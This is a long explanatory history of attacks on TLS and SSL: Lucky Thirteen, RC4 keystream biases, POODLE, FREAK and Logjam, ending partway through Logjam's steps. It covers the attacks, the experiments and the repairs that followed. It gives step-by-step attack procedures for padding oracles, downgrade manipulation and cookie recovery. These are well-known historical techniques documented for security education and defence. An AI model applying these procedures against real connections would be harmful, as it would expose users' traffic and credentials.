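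The attack depends on a coincidence between the length of the MAC and the 13 bytes that TLS puts in front of the content. If TLS had put 12 bytes there, a single 00 byte of padding would also have saved a step, and the attacker could have found the last byte with at most 256 masks. AlFardan and Paterson wrote that "13 is lucky, but 12 would have been luckier". With MD5 or SHA-256, whose MACs are 16 and 32 bytes long, only six or more bytes of valid padding save a step. An attacker would have to try up to 2^48 masks, unless they already knew five of those six bytes.

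### What the experiments measured

AlFardan and Paterson connected a client, a server and an attacking computer to the same 100 Mbps network switch. The client and server ran OpenSSL 1.0.1, and the server had a single 1.87 GHz processor core. The attacking program captured a record, sent the server an altered version and timed the error message. Each altered record ended the session, so the client had to send the same secret again in a new session.

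They began with the easier task of telling two 288-byte messages apart. One ended in 256 bytes with the value FF, and the other in a single 00 byte. The attacker cut off the real MAC and padding, so the server mistook the end of the message for padding. It removed 256 bytes from the first message and one byte from the second, so checking the first message's MAC took at least four fewer compression steps in the hash function. The median arrival times of the error messages differed by about 2.5 microseconds. The attack identified the message correctly 76% of the time with one session and every time with 128.

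To recover unknown text, the attacker has to detect a single compression step, about a quarter of that difference. This requires many measurements for each mask:

| Attacker's advantage | TLS sessions needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2^23 (8.4 million) per block | Estimate; about 64 hours |
| The text is in base64, which uses only 64 characters | 2^19 (524,288) per block | Estimate |
| Knows one of the block's last two bytes | 2^16 (65,536) for each other byte | Measured for one byte; half as many sessions worked 93% of the time |
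| Runs a script in the victim's browser, as in BEAST, to position a base64 cookie | 2^13 (8,192) per byte of cookie | Estimate |

AlFardan and Paterson tested the hardest part of the attack, finding two bytes at once, on DTLS, a version of TLS for applications such as internet calls. They did not carry out the full attack on TLS. A bad record does not end a DTLS session, so the whole attack can run in one session. The attacker can also send several copies of a false record in quick succession to add up their delays. With ten copies at a time, 2^19 trials found both bytes 93% of the time. When they sent single copies to imitate TLS, 2^23 trials were enough.

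The attack on DTLS was therefore practical, but the one on TLS was a threat only in some circumstances. AlFardan and Paterson expected the TLS attack to fail, or to need a very large number of sessions, if the attacker was more than a couple of network hops from the server. A hostile internet provider or another customer in the same data centre could be close enough.

They also attacked GnuTLS experimentally and read the source code of NSS (used by Firefox and Chrome), PolarSSL, CyaSSL, BouncyCastle and OpenJDK. All six had some form of the weakness. GnuTLS went against the TLS advice by removing as many bytes as the last byte indicated, even when the padding was wrong. This limited the leak to the last byte of each block, but made the leak easier to exploit. PolarSSL's code had the same flaw as OpenSSL's, but by default it sent no error messages after a failed decryption, which broke the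 TLS rules and happened to stop the attack. CyaSSL did not check the padding bytes at all, so it was still open to Moeller's older attack, which recovers one byte of each block.

AlFardan and Paterson called the weakness a flaw in the specification rather than a bug in particular programs, because it was in the recommended procedure. Alfredo Pironti and colleagues had already described essentially the same timing difference in September 2012, but thought it too small to measure over a network. Adam Langley had also explained, in a comment in the TLS code of the Go programming language, how an attacker could use the missing hash block to decrypt a record. He recalls in ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) that he left the code unchanged because it leaked no more than OpenSSL did.

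Paterson had also co-written a 2011 proof that the TLS combination of MAC, padding and CBC was secure. Unlike earlier proofs, it covered the padding. It assumed that decryption never reveals why a record failed, and none of the seven libraries fully met that assumption.

### A repair of 500 lines

AlFardan and Paterson found that a natural defense, adding a random delay to each error message, was surprisingly ineffective because an attacker can remove much of the randomness by taking more measurements. They recommended that a receiver perform the same number of compression steps for all records of a given size, adding dummy steps where necessary. When they built this into OpenSSL, the timing difference shrank from 2.5 microseconds to 0.32 microseconds.

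OpenSSL adopted a stricter approach, constant-time code. The processor executes the same instructions and reads the same memory addresses whatever the decrypted record contains. Langley wrote an early version of the patch and explains the method. An ordinary padding check looks only at the bytes that belong to the padding, so it takes longer when there is more padding. The constant-time check looks at every byte that could be padding and uses a mask to ignore the rest:

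```
for each of the 255 bytes before the length byte:
    mask   = all ones if the byte is part of the padding, otherwise all zeros
    errors = errors OR (mask AND (byte XOR padding_length))
```

The MAC needs similar treatment. The message can end in any of the last several hash blocks, depending on the padding, so the program computes a result for each possible ending and uses masks to keep the right one. It also has to extract the received MAC from an unknown position without revealing that position through its memory accesses.

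AlFardan and Paterson tested an early version of this fix and still found a timing difference. Langley measured 18,020 cycles for a record with a lot of padding and 18,004 for one with little. He traced the difference to a single division, which takes Intel processors longer for some numbers than others. The difference was probably too small to exploit, but he removed it because people had twice before believed the problem was solved.

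The finished patch added about 500 lines of C and contained another mistake, which remained for three years. In May 2016 OpenSSL (2016) announced that the new padding check no longer made sure a record was long enough to hold both a MAC and padding. On servers that used a processor's built-in AES instructions, this created a new padding oracle that an attacker could use to decrypt traffic.

### Amazon's simpler repair

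In June 2015 Amazon released s2n, a TLS library of about 6,000 lines, compared with about 70,000 for the TLS code in OpenSSL. Amazon wanted a program short enough for people to check, and it had gone through three outside evaluations before release. To defend against Lucky Thirteen, s2n passed the same number of bytes to HMAC whatever the padding, and after an error it waited a random time of up to ten seconds.

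Albrecht and Paterson, in *Lucky Microseconds*, found a way around both. HMAC stores incoming bytes and runs the compression function only when it has 64 of them, so equal numbers of bytes do not guarantee equal numbers of steps. In their example, a false record contains 80 bytes of plaintext and uses a SHA-256 MAC. If its last byte is between 00 and 04, the MAC covers at least 56 bytes and takes five steps. Otherwise it covers at most 55 and takes four. s2n then adds dummy bytes to even out the work, but these bring the stored total to only 60, so no further step runs and the difference of about 500 cycles remains.

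The random wait was long, but it did not fully hide the 500-cycle difference because s2n chose it in whole microseconds, each 3,300 cycles on the test computer. An attacker can divide the measured time by 3,300 and keep only the remainder, which removes most of the wait and leaves traces of the difference. The attacker still needs statistics to detect those traces, because the operating system does not wake a program at an exact moment. Albrecht and Paterson confirmed the leak in the real library but did not use it to recover a secret.

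Birr-Pixton (2015), in *Lucky 13 in Amazon S2N*, had pointed out the HMAC problem to Amazon the day after the release. In July Amazon changed the code to equalise compression steps and switched to waits measured in nanoseconds. The first change mistakenly allowed eight bytes, instead of nine, for the data that a hash function adds to a message. The programmer, the reviewers and the researchers all knew HMAC well but missed the error, which Manuel Barbosa and colleagues found later.

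Amazon had considered copying OpenSSL's repair, but explained in AWS's *s2n and Lucky 13* that this would have enlarged s2n by almost 10% and made it harder to understand. Small programming errors can expose a server's memory or let an attacker take it over, which is much worse than a timing leak that few people could exploit. Amazon estimated that stealing an eight-character password from the original s2n would take around 20 years, and no production system had used the affected versions. OpenSSL's 2016 mistake supports Amazon's concern about complicated code.

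Later attacks, however, weakened the case for partial repairs. In *Pseudo Constant Time Implementations of TLS Are Only Pseudo Secure* (2018), Ronen, Paterson and Shamir broke fully patched versions of s2n, GnuTLS, mbed TLS (formerly PolarSSL) and wolfSSL (formerly CyaSSL). These libraries took roughly the same time whatever the padding, but they still read different parts of memory depending on it. A program on the same processor, such as one in another customer's virtual machine, could detect this through the cache, the fast memory that programs share. All four libraries also mishandled the longer hash function SHA-384, and in three of them an attacker could exploit the errors over the network without sharing a processor. The vulnerable HMAC code in s2n had passed formal verification, a mathematical check that a program meets its specification.

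OpenSSL's constant-time code, which had been corrected by then, resisted these attacks. Amazon decided to adopt the version in BoringSSL, Google's variant of OpenSSL. The IETF had meanwhile defined an extension that removes the cause of the problem by computing the MAC after encryption, but hardly anyone used it. In April 2018, more than 10% of TLS connections still computed the MAC before encryption.

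### How RC4 reveals repeated text

RC4 has no padding, so Lucky Thirteen does not affect it. It keeps a table S with the numbers 0 to 255 in an order that depends on the key. For each byte of keystream, it does the following, with all sums modulo 256:

```
i = i + 1
j = j + S[i]
swap S[i] and S[j]
output S[S[i] + S[j]]
```

XORing this keystream with the plaintext would hide the text if every output value were equally likely, but RC4 produces some values too often. In 2001 Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that the second byte is 00 in about one in 128 keystreams, twice as often as it should be. TLS uses that byte to encrypt part of the Finished message, which differs in each connection, so the discovery did not lead directly to an attack on TLS. Many other positions have smaller biases.

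Suppose a cookie contains the letter K (4B in hexadecimal) at a position where the keystream byte is 00 slightly more often than it should be. XORing with 00 changes nothing, so 4B becomes the most common ciphertext byte at that position. To see this, the attacker needs many encryptions of the same cookie under different keys. A typical bias adds 1/65,536 to the normal probability of 1/256. In 2^26 sessions (67 million), each value should appear about 262,000 times, and 4B appears about 1,000 times more. Chance alone typically moves each count by about 500, so one of the 255 other values may still appear more often than 4B. In 2^32 sessions (4.3 billion), the surplus is about 65,000 and the typical chance variation is only about 4,000, so 4B stands out clearly.

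Counting the most common byte fails at positions where several values have similar biases. AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues (2013), in *On the Security of RC4 in TLS*, therefore generated keystreams from 2^44 random keys and measured the probability of every value at each of the first 256 positions. For each possible plaintext byte, they then calculated how well the observed ciphertexts fitted these probabilities:

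```
score(guess) = sum over all k of  N(k ⊕ guess) × log p(k)

N(c) = number of times ciphertext byte c appeared
p(k) = measured probability of keystream byte k
```

The attacker picks the guess with the highest score. In simulations with 2^26 sessions, this method recovered each of the first 46 bytes more than half the time, although the first 36 belong to the Finished message. If the text contained only hexadecimal digits, the same number of sessions was enough for the first 112 bytes. With 2^32 sessions, the success rate was at least 96% at all 256 positions.

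Browsers usually send the cookie after other headers, beyond these positions, so the team used biases in pairs of neighbouring keystream bytes, which Scott Fluhrer and David McGrew had published in 2000. At most positions, for example, two zero bytes in a row are more likely than in random data by one part in 256. These biases continue throughout the keystream, so the attacker can collect all the encryptions from one long connection. The method recovered a complete 16-byte cookie in 72% of 128 simulated trials with 8 × 2^30 encryptions, and in all of them with 13 × 2^30 (about 14 billion).

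A script in Firefox could generate 6 million suitable requests an hour, so the attack would have taken about 2,000 hours, or almost three months. AlFardan and colleagues did not consider this a practical threat yet. But the attacker only had to record the traffic somewhere along its path, without being near the server or measuring any timing. The researchers found it "both surprising and alarming" that such simple statistics worked against such a heavily studied protocol.

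### No good option for server operators

On 4 February, Langley had advised server operators to prefer RC4 to protect against Lucky Thirteen. Browsers could protect their users against BEAST by splitting records, but they could not fix a server's timing leak. Langley also told operators to install the CBC patches, because otherwise the web would depend on RC4 alone. In *Lucky Thirteen*, AlFardan and Paterson had called RC4 the simplest countermeasure but advised against it because of its known biases. When they and their colleagues announced the RC4 attack five weeks later, much of the web had already switched to RC4 on the advice that followed BEAST.

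Cryptographers now had to reverse the earlier advice and steer operators away from RC4. In another *Attack of the week* post, Matthew Green urged sites to stop using RC4 as their main cipher. On their website, AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues suggested returning to CBC if both client and server had been patched against BEAST and Lucky Thirteen. Mozilla also ranked AES above RC4 in its guide for server operators, *Security/Server Side TLS*, reasoning that attacks on RC4 had no remedy and would probably get worse.

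RC4 had no comparable patch. Both sides could discard the first few hundred bytes of keystream, but TLS had no way to negotiate this, and it would not have stopped the attack on pairs of bytes. AlFardan and colleagues recommended AES-GCM for the long term, but it required TLS 1.2, and *Lucky Thirteen* cites a January 2013 survey of 200,000 websites in which only 11.4% supported that version. The attacks helped to change this. Google concentrated on adding TLS 1.2 and AES-GCM to Chrome, and by 2018 more than 80% of TLS connections used AES-GCM.

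The IETF prohibited RC4 in RFC 7465, *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015), which forbids clients to offer RC4 and servers to choose it in every version of TLS. If a client offers nothing else, the server must end the handshake. Popov, who worked at Microsoft, cited the 2013 attacks, which needed 2^26 sessions or 13 × 2^30 encryptions, and judged them to be "on the verge of becoming practically exploitable". The IETF announced the RFC on 18 February 2015 (*RFC 7465 on Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites*, 2015), almost two years after those attacks and about 14 years after Mantin and Shamir published the bias in the second byte. It still acted before anyone had shown that stealing a cookie was practical, whereas in TLS 1.1 it had left a known timing leak open because nobody had yet exploited it.

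The rule did not remove RC4 from existing software. A few hours after the announcement, Salz (2015) proposed in *FW*, a message to OpenSSL's developers, moving RC4 to the library's group of weak ciphers, but in a version not due until the end of the year.

The attacks improved within months. Mantin's *Bar Mitzvah Attack* used a 13-year-old weakness in how RC4 handles certain keys to recover parts of the encrypted text. Other cryptographers combined the keystream biases with statistics on which passwords people choose, and could often recover a password from 2^26 encryptions. In the summer of 2015, researchers reduced the number of encryptions needed to steal a 16-character cookie to 9 × 2^27 (about 1.2 billion), with a success rate of 94%. They also used Mantin's 2005 finding that a pair of keystream bytes tends to recur after a short gap. An attacker who knows the text on either side of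 the cookie can work out the keystream there, and the bias then helps predict the keystream that encrypts the cookie. Collecting enough traffic took about 75 hours, compared with the 2,000 hours estimated in 2013.

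## 2014: POODLE and the browsers' fallback to SSL 3.0

On 14 October 2014, while the IETF was still preparing its ban on RC4, the Google engineers Bodo Moeller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz published an attack on SSL 3.0 called POODLE (Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption). Moeller had described the underlying weakness in 2003, and Duong had helped create BEAST and CRIME. SSL 3.0 was almost 18 years old, and TLS 1.0 had replaced it in 1999. Firefox used SSL 3.0 for about 0.3% of encrypted connections, according to Mozilla's *The POODLE Attack and the End of SSL 3.0* (2014). But nearly every browser and server still supported it, and an attacker could make them use it.

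### How a broken connection led to SSL 3.0

In the hello messages, SSL 3.0 is version 3.0, TLS 1.0 is 3.1, TLS 1.1 is 3.2, and TLS 1.2 is 3.3. The server should pick the highest version that both sides support, even if the client offers one newer than the server's software. For example, a TLS 1.2 server that receives 3.8, a version that doesn't exist, should answer 3.3. The Finished messages reveal any change to these numbers in transit.

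Some servers instead closed the connection when they received a version number they did not know. Nick Sullivan of the network company Cloudflare writes in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that browser makers could turn on TLS 1.2 and let some websites stop working, wait for the owners to repair their servers, or retry failed connections with an older version. TLS 1.2 had been out for a year without the servers improving, and people expect websites to keep working after a browser update. Most browsers therefore retried, first with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0 and finally SSL 3.0. Sullivan links this practice to the arrival of TLS 1.2, but it was older. In 2011, when most browsers did not yet support TLS 1.2, Adam Langley had described them falling back to SSL 3.0.

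Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, call these retries the "downgrade dance". A browser cannot tell whether a connection failed because of a faulty server, a network problem or an attacker, so an attacker can lead it down to SSL 3.0:

1. The browser sends a ClientHello for TLS 1.2. The attacker blocks it.
2. The browser retries with TLS 1.1 and then TLS 1.0. The attacker blocks these attempts too.
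3. The browser sends a ClientHello that gives SSL 3.0 as its highest version. The attacker lets it through.
4. The server takes the browser for an old one and agrees to use SSL 3.0.

The Finished messages do not prevent this downgrade, because they cover only the messages of one connection. The attacker changes nothing in the last connection, where the browser itself offers SSL 3.0 as its highest version.

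### A copied block in place of the padding

An SSL 3.0 receiver cannot check the padding, because the MAC does not cover it and only its last byte, the length, has a fixed meaning. This weakness is easiest to exploit when the content and MAC exactly fill a whole number of blocks, because the sender must then add a full block of padding. With AES, that block contains 15 arbitrary bytes followed by a byte with the value 15.

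Call this final ciphertext block C(n). The attacker replaces it with a copy of an earlier block, C(i), whose last plaintext byte is part of the victim's cookie. The server decrypts the copy as D(C(i)) ⊕ C(n−1) and reads the last byte as the padding length:

- If the byte is 0F, the server discards the whole block, including 15 bytes of nonsense. The rest of the record is intact, so the MAC is correct and the server accepts the record.
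- If the byte is smaller, the server removes too little padding and looks for the MAC in the wrong place. The check fails.
- If the byte is larger, the padding is longer than SSL 3.0 allows, and the server rejects the record.

A rejected record ends the connection, so the attacker can see what happened without reading any encrypted messages. When the server accepts a record, the attacker can calculate the secret byte:

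```
Record accepted:  D(C(i)) ⊕ C(n−1)  ends in 0F
CBC decryption:   P(i) = D(C(i)) ⊕ C(i−1)

Last byte of P(i) = 0F ⊕ last byte of C(n−1) ⊕ last byte of C(i−1)
```

Suppose the secret byte is the letter K, or 4B. Each attempt uses a new connection with new keys, so the ciphertext changes every time:

```
                            Failed attempt     Successful attempt
C(i−1) ends in              3C                 A2
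D(C(i)) ends in             4B ⊕ 3C = 77       4B ⊕ A2 = E9
C(n−1) ends in              51                 E6
Server reads as length      77 ⊕ 51 = 26       E9 ⊕ E6 = 0F
```

The attacker sees only the first and third rows, which are ciphertext. After the successful attempt, they calculate 0F ⊕ E6 ⊕ A2 and get 4B, the letter K.

Each attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of success, so finding a byte takes 256 requests on average. Vaudenay's padding oracle attack needs half as many because the attacker chooses which value to test next, whereas a POODLE attacker depends on the values the new keys produce and may test the same one several times.

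A script in the victim's browser sends the requests. It first requests `/`, then `/A`, `/AA` and so on, until the encrypted record grows by a block, which takes at most 16 requests. The padding then fills a whole block. Next, the script adjusts the lengths of the address and of the request's body, which comes after the cookie, so that the first unknown cookie byte falls at the end of a block. Once that byte is known, the script makes the address one character shorter and the body one character longer. This moves the next cookie byte into position without changing the total length.

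Netcraft, an internet monitoring company, calculated that recovering a 32-byte cookie would take just over 8,000 requests. Lucky Thirteen, even in its most favourable form, needed about that many to recover a single byte, and it also required precise timing. In ImperialViolet's *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014), Langley called POODLE more practical than BEAST because the attacker needs less control over the plaintext. The attacker can use ordinary complete requests, as in CRIME.

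TLS prevents the attack by fixing the value of every padding byte. For the attack to work, a copied AES block would have to decrypt to 16 bytes with the value 15, and the chance of that is 1 in 2^128. In 2003 Moeller had not expected two programs that supported TLS to end up using SSL 3.0, but the browsers' retries made this easy.

### The fallback signal

Moeller and Langley had already designed a fix for the retries, and Chrome and Google's servers had used it since February 2014. When a browser retries with a lower version, it adds a dummy cipher suite, TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, to its list. A server that supports the signal checks whether it can use a higher version than the one in the ClientHello. If it can, the retry was unnecessary, and the server ends the connection with an inappropriate_fallback alert.

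In a POODLE attack, for example, the server would receive a request for SSL 3.0 together with the signal. A server that supports TLS 1.2 would refuse to continue. An old server that supports only SSL 3.0 would skip the unknown suite and connect as before. The attacker cannot delete the signal, because the hash in Finished covers the cipher list. The 2010 repair for renegotiation had also used a made-up suite, and it was the natural choice here because SSL 3.0 does not support extensions.

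The signal also stops an attacker from forcing a connection down from TLS 1.2 to TLS 1.1 or 1.0, which would remove authenticated encryption. The IETF published it in April 2015 as RFC 7507, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015), which states that the signal is "not a suitable substitute for proper TLS version negotiation". The signal protects a connection only if both the client and the server have been updated, and the RFC recommends but does not require that clients send it.

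The signal could also cause connections to fail when a website ran on several servers and its operator updated them one at a time. A browser might offer TLS 1.2 to an old server that mishandled the version number, causing the connection to fail. If the browser then retried with the signal and reached an updated server, that server would reject the connection. Moeller and Langley told operators to update the software on every server with the new protocol versions turned off, and then turn them on.

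In *POODLE attack against SSLv3*, Wheeler (2014) thought the signal was not an immediate answer to POODLE, because it was still a draft and few programs supported it. TLS 1.0 was available almost everywhere, so most people could simply turn SSL 3.0 off.

### Switching SSL 3.0 off

Möller and colleagues concluded that SSL 3.0 had no secure cipher suites left, since its only widely used alternative to CBC was RC4, which was also insecure. Håvard Molland had suggested splitting records so that the last block always contained several bytes with fixed values, which would have made a copied block very unlikely to be accepted. The specification allowed this, but it had also allowed the record splitting that browsers introduced against BEAST, and that splitting had broken many sites. Langley decided to concentrate on removing the fallback instead.

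Few people still needed SSL 3.0. Mozilla named Internet Explorer 6 as the only remaining browser without TLS 1.0, although Wheeler notes that it supported TLS 1.0 but had it turned off by default. Censys' *The POODLE Attack and Tracking SSLv3 Deployment* reports a scan of the million most popular websites, in which 1,186 of the 560,486 sites that offered encryption (about 0.2%) supported nothing newer than SSL 3.0. Netcraft found that two important sites, Citibank and Bank of America, accepted only SSL 3.0.

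Chrome 39 stopped falling back to SSL 3.0 on 18 November, and Firefox 34 disabled the version altogether on 1 December. Before Chrome 39, users had to start Chrome with a special command to avoid SSL 3.0. Chrome had once had a setting for this, but its developers removed it because the 1990s name change from SSL to TLS confused people, who assumed that SSL 3.0 was newer than TLS 1.0 and turned off the wrong one.

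Server support for SSL 3.0 fell quickly at first. When POODLE was disclosed, 96.9% of the encrypted sites in the Censys scan accepted it. *Support for SSL v3 is eroding* (Ristić, 2014) reports that the share in SSL Pulse, a monthly survey of popular sites, fell from 98% in October to 60.6% in November. Large content delivery networks, which serve many websites at once, were among the first to turn off SSL 3.0. The decline then slowed. SecurityWeek reported that the share was about half after five months, and Sullivan reports that more than 10% of the surveyed sites still accepted SSL 3.0 in late 2017.

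Less popular servers lagged further behind. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) used scans of the whole internet and found that more than 45% of servers supported SSL 3.0 in September 2015 and just under 25% in May 2018. It also found that SSL 3.0 already made up an insignificant share of real connections at several universities and research networks, mostly in North America, by mid-2014, before POODLE became public. Measuring only actual use would have understated the danger, because an attacker needed only a browser and a server that still supported SSL 3.0.

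In June 2015 the IETF banned SSL 3.0 in RFC 7568, *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015). The RFC requires programs to respond to any version 3.0 hello by sending an alert and closing the connection. It describes SSL 3.0 as beyond repair because the fixes for several of its flaws relied on extensions. These included the fixes for renegotiation and Triple Handshake, and the option to compute the MAC after encryption. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) listed no popular site that chose SSL 3.0 when a scanner connected, though some sites might still accept it from an old client.

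### TLS products that skipped the padding check

POODLE could also work against TLS, including TLS 1.2, if a programmer reused SSL 3.0 decryption code that did not check the padding bytes. The mistake was easy to miss because any valid TLS padding is also valid SSL 3.0 padding, so everything would appear to work. Browser makers were removing SSL 3.0 on the assumption that TLS was safe from POODLE.

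Brian Smith pointed out on the IETF's TLS mailing list that old versions of NSS, Mozilla's library, had this flaw. Langley suspected there were more cases and wrote a scanner, which found several major sites that were vulnerable, as he recounts in ImperialViolet's *The POODLE bites again* (2014). One of them used a device made by F5 to handle its encrypted connections, and Langley contacted the company on 21 October. F5 replied that some of the affected sites were not its customers, which led him to a second manufacturer, A10. He emailed several people there on 30 October, got no reply and did not find the right person until 13 November. Yngve Pettersen discovered the problem independently.

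Langley published the finding on 8 December, when both companies had patches ready. He soon added that products from Fortinet, Cisco, IBM and Juniper might also be affected. *POODLE bites TLS* (Ristic, 2014) reported that about 10% of servers were vulnerable. The attack was slightly easier than the original because the attacker did not have to force the browser down to SSL 3.0 first. Recovering a 16-character cookie still took about 4,096 requests.

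At least for TLS 1.1 and 1.2, this was a bug in the implementations, not the specification, so each manufacturer could fix its own products. AlFardan and Paterson had found the same omission in the CyaSSL library in 2013, so other programmers had already been warned. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the bug, because honest clients always send correct padding.

### Was version negotiation at fault?

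Langley wrote that SSL/TLS has "a perfectly good version negotiation mechanism" and that browsers broke it by retrying. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) similarly traces POODLE's downgrade to a technique used by clients. The attack supports this view because the attacker never had to forge a Finished message or alter a version number, and a browser that did not retry would have been safe with any server that supported TLS.

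Sullivan agrees that negotiation is simple to explain but calls it a design "antipattern". A server that mishandles unknown versions works normally until a new version appears, so its programmers don't notice the fault until the code is running on many machines and may take years to replace. Langley himself has compared such features to a door hinge that rusts because people rarely open the door.

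Later events support Sullivan's argument. In 2016, engineers tested how servers responded to the version number planned for TLS 1.3, and in many measurements more than 3% of servers disconnected. POODLE had been widely publicised less than two years earlier, so carelessness by a few programmers does not fully explain the failures. The negotiation was cryptographically sound, but it relied on servers to handle a case that almost never came up.

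Wheeler thought the technical details mattered less than the industry's failure to retire SSL 3.0 for 15 years. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green explained why nobody had wanted to disable it first. Browser makers did not want users to see a blank page when a site supported only SSL 3.0, and server administrators did not want to lose visitors who used Internet Explorer 6. Anyone who disabled it would have lost users immediately to prevent an attack that nobody had yet demonstrated.

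Sullivan reports that removing SSL 3.0 from browsers had very little effect except to break some sites that supported nothing else. Browsers kept the retries for longer because they still needed them for servers that mishandled newer TLS versions. Most of the affected sites eventually fixed their servers, after years of slow connections caused by the retries. Firefox removed the insecure fallback in 2015 and Chrome in 2016.

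## 2015 and 2016: FREAK, Logjam, SLOTH and DROWN

In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption in software that American companies sold abroad. SSL and TLS 1.0 therefore included deliberately weak "export-grade" cipher suites, which encrypted data with 40-bit keys and exchanged keys using RSA or Diffie-Hellman numbers of at most 512 bits. These keys were meant to be weak enough for the US National Security Agency (NSA) to break but too strong for almost anyone else. If a server's certificate contained a longer RSA key, the server created a short temporary key for export RSA suites, signed it with the long one and sent it in a ServerKeyExchange message. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, TLS 1.1 prohibited the suites in 2006, and browsers stopped offering them. In 2015, however, many servers still accepted them, and mainstream TLS libraries still contained the code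 for them.

FREAK exploited export-grade RSA keys, Logjam exploited export-grade Diffie-Hellman keys, and DROWN exploited 40-bit ciphers. SLOTH exploited an obsolete hash function. In *Attacks on Authenticated Key Exchange in TLS*, Bhargavan dates FREAK to March 2015, Logjam to May 2015 and SLOTH to January 2016. DROWN followed in 2016.

### FREAK: an RSA key the client had not requested

In an ordinary RSA handshake, the client encrypts the premaster secret with the key in the server's certificate, so the server has no reason to send a ServerKeyExchange message. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe clients that accepted one anyway. An attacker on the network could exploit this as follows:

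1. The browser offers ordinary RSA suites. The attacker replaces them with an export RSA suite and forwards the message.
2. The server accepts the export suite. The attacker changes the reply so that the browser sees an ordinary RSA suite.
3. The server sends its certificate, followed by a temporary 512-bit RSA key and a signature. The attacker forwards all of this unchanged.
4. The browser should now end the connection, because no ServerKeyExchange belongs in this handshake. A faulty browser instead checks the signature, finds it valid and replaces the long key from the certificate with the short one.
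5. The browser encrypts the premaster secret with the 512-bit key. The attacker, who has factored that key, decrypts the secret, derives all the session keys and forges the server's Finished message.

From then on the attacker can read what the browser sends and answer in the server's name.

To factor the key, the attacker has to find the two primes whose product is the 512-bit modulus. In 1999 this took a large academic team seven months. In 2009 a single computer did it in two and a half months. For the FREAK demonstration, Nadia Heninger factored keys from prominent websites within hours on computers rented from Amazon. With better software, even someone without expertise could soon factor a key in less than four hours for $75.

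Four hours is still much longer than a browser will wait for a handshake. But creating RSA keys is slow, so many servers made one export key when they started and used it until they restarted, typically days later. An attacker could fetch the key, factor it and then attack every vulnerable visitor until the server restarted.

In an internet-wide scan, more than 25% of HTTPS servers still supported export RSA. OpenSSL and the TLS libraries of Apple and Microsoft all had the same bug, so the faulty clients included Safari, Internet Explorer, Opera, Android's browser and some versions of Chrome.

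The server's signature covers the temporary key and the random values from the hello messages, but not the cipher suite, an omission that Wagner and Schneier had criticised in 1996. The client therefore could not detect the attacker's changes by checking the signature. A client that followed the standard would still have rejected the extra message and been safe. FREAK was thus mainly a bug in client software, and server operators made it exploitable by leaving export suites switched on.

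### Testing libraries with forbidden message sequences

A TLS program needs a state machine to keep track of which messages it has sent and received and which may come next. Beurdouche and colleagues point out that the TLS standard does not define one. The standard lists the messages for each kind of handshake, later documents add more lists, and every programmer has to merge them.

"A Messy State of the Union" uses two invented cipher suites to show the danger of combining handshakes in one program. Between Hello and Finished, the client receives messages A and B in one suite, and C and D in the other. To reuse existing code, a programmer might let the client accept A or C, followed by B or D. The program then handles both suites correctly, but it also accepts A followed by D, a handshake that nobody designed or analysed. If C was supposed to contain the server's signature, a client that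 accepts A in its place never checks the signature.

OpenSSL's client had grown in this way over 17 years. During the handshake, it checked for a ServerKeyExchange message. If another message arrived instead, the code treated ServerKeyExchange as optional and moved on. If ServerKeyExchange arrived, the code processed it, even when the chosen cipher suite did not allow it. Connecting to ordinary servers would never have exposed the mistake, because they do not send the message when the suite forbids it.

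The researchers therefore built a tool, FlexTLS, that sends well-formed messages in any order. They took sequences the standard allows and altered them by leaving out a required message, jumping from one kind of handshake to another, or repeating an earlier message. A correct program answers such a sequence with an alert and closes the connection. The test that revealed FREAK began an RSA handshake and then jumped to the ServerKeyExchange of a Diffie-Hellman handshake.

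The table shows how many of the forbidden sequences exposed a bug in each library:

| Library | As client | As server |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 3 of 83 | 6 of 94 |
| GnuTLS | 0 of 83 | 2 of 94 |
| NSS (Firefox) | 9 of 83 | not tested |
| SecureTransport (Apple) | 3 of 83 | not tested |
| Java | 6 of 71 | 46 of 94 |
| Mono | 32 of 35 | 34 of 38 |
| CyaSSL | 19 of 41 | 20 of 47 |

Java's client failed only six tests, but one combination of its bugs was worse than FREAK. An attacker could send a copy of PayPal's certificate, which anyone can download, and then skip straight to the Finished message. The client had not yet computed a master secret, so it checked that message with an empty secret, which the attacker could use too. Because the attacker had also skipped ChangeCipherSpec, the client never switched on encryption and accepted the attacker's unencrypted data as PayPal's. CyaSSL's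 client had a similar flaw, and exploiting it only required sending 12 zero bytes as the Finished value.

The tests covered eight libraries and found serious flaws in six. One of the eight, miTLS, was the researchers' own, and they had proved that its code follows their reference state machine. They also wrote a new state machine for OpenSSL in about 500 lines and verified it mathematically. Partly because of this work, OpenSSL's developers rewrote the library's state machine from scratch for version 1.1.0.

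### Logjam: a weak prime in a valid message

Two months after FREAK, many of the same researchers published a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman. This time the client did not have to accept a message at the wrong time. The steps below follow Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, an updated version of their 2015 paper:

1. The browser offers suites with ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The attacker replaces them with an export Diffie-Hellman suite and forwards the message.
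2. The server accepts the export suite. The attacker changes the reply so that it names the ordinary suite.
3. The server sends its certificate and a ServerKeyExchange message. The message contains a 512-bit prime p, a number g, the public value g^x mod p and a signature. The attacker forwards everything unchanged.
4. The browser checks the signature and finds it valid. It treats p as the server's choice for ordinary Diffie-Hellman and replies with its own value, g^y mod p.
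5. The attacker calculates the server's secret x from g^x mod p. With x and the browser's value, the attacker can compute g^(xy) mod p, which is the premaster secret.
6. The browser and the server have seen different hello messages, so their Finished values do not match. The attacker keeps the server's message back and sends the browser a forged one.

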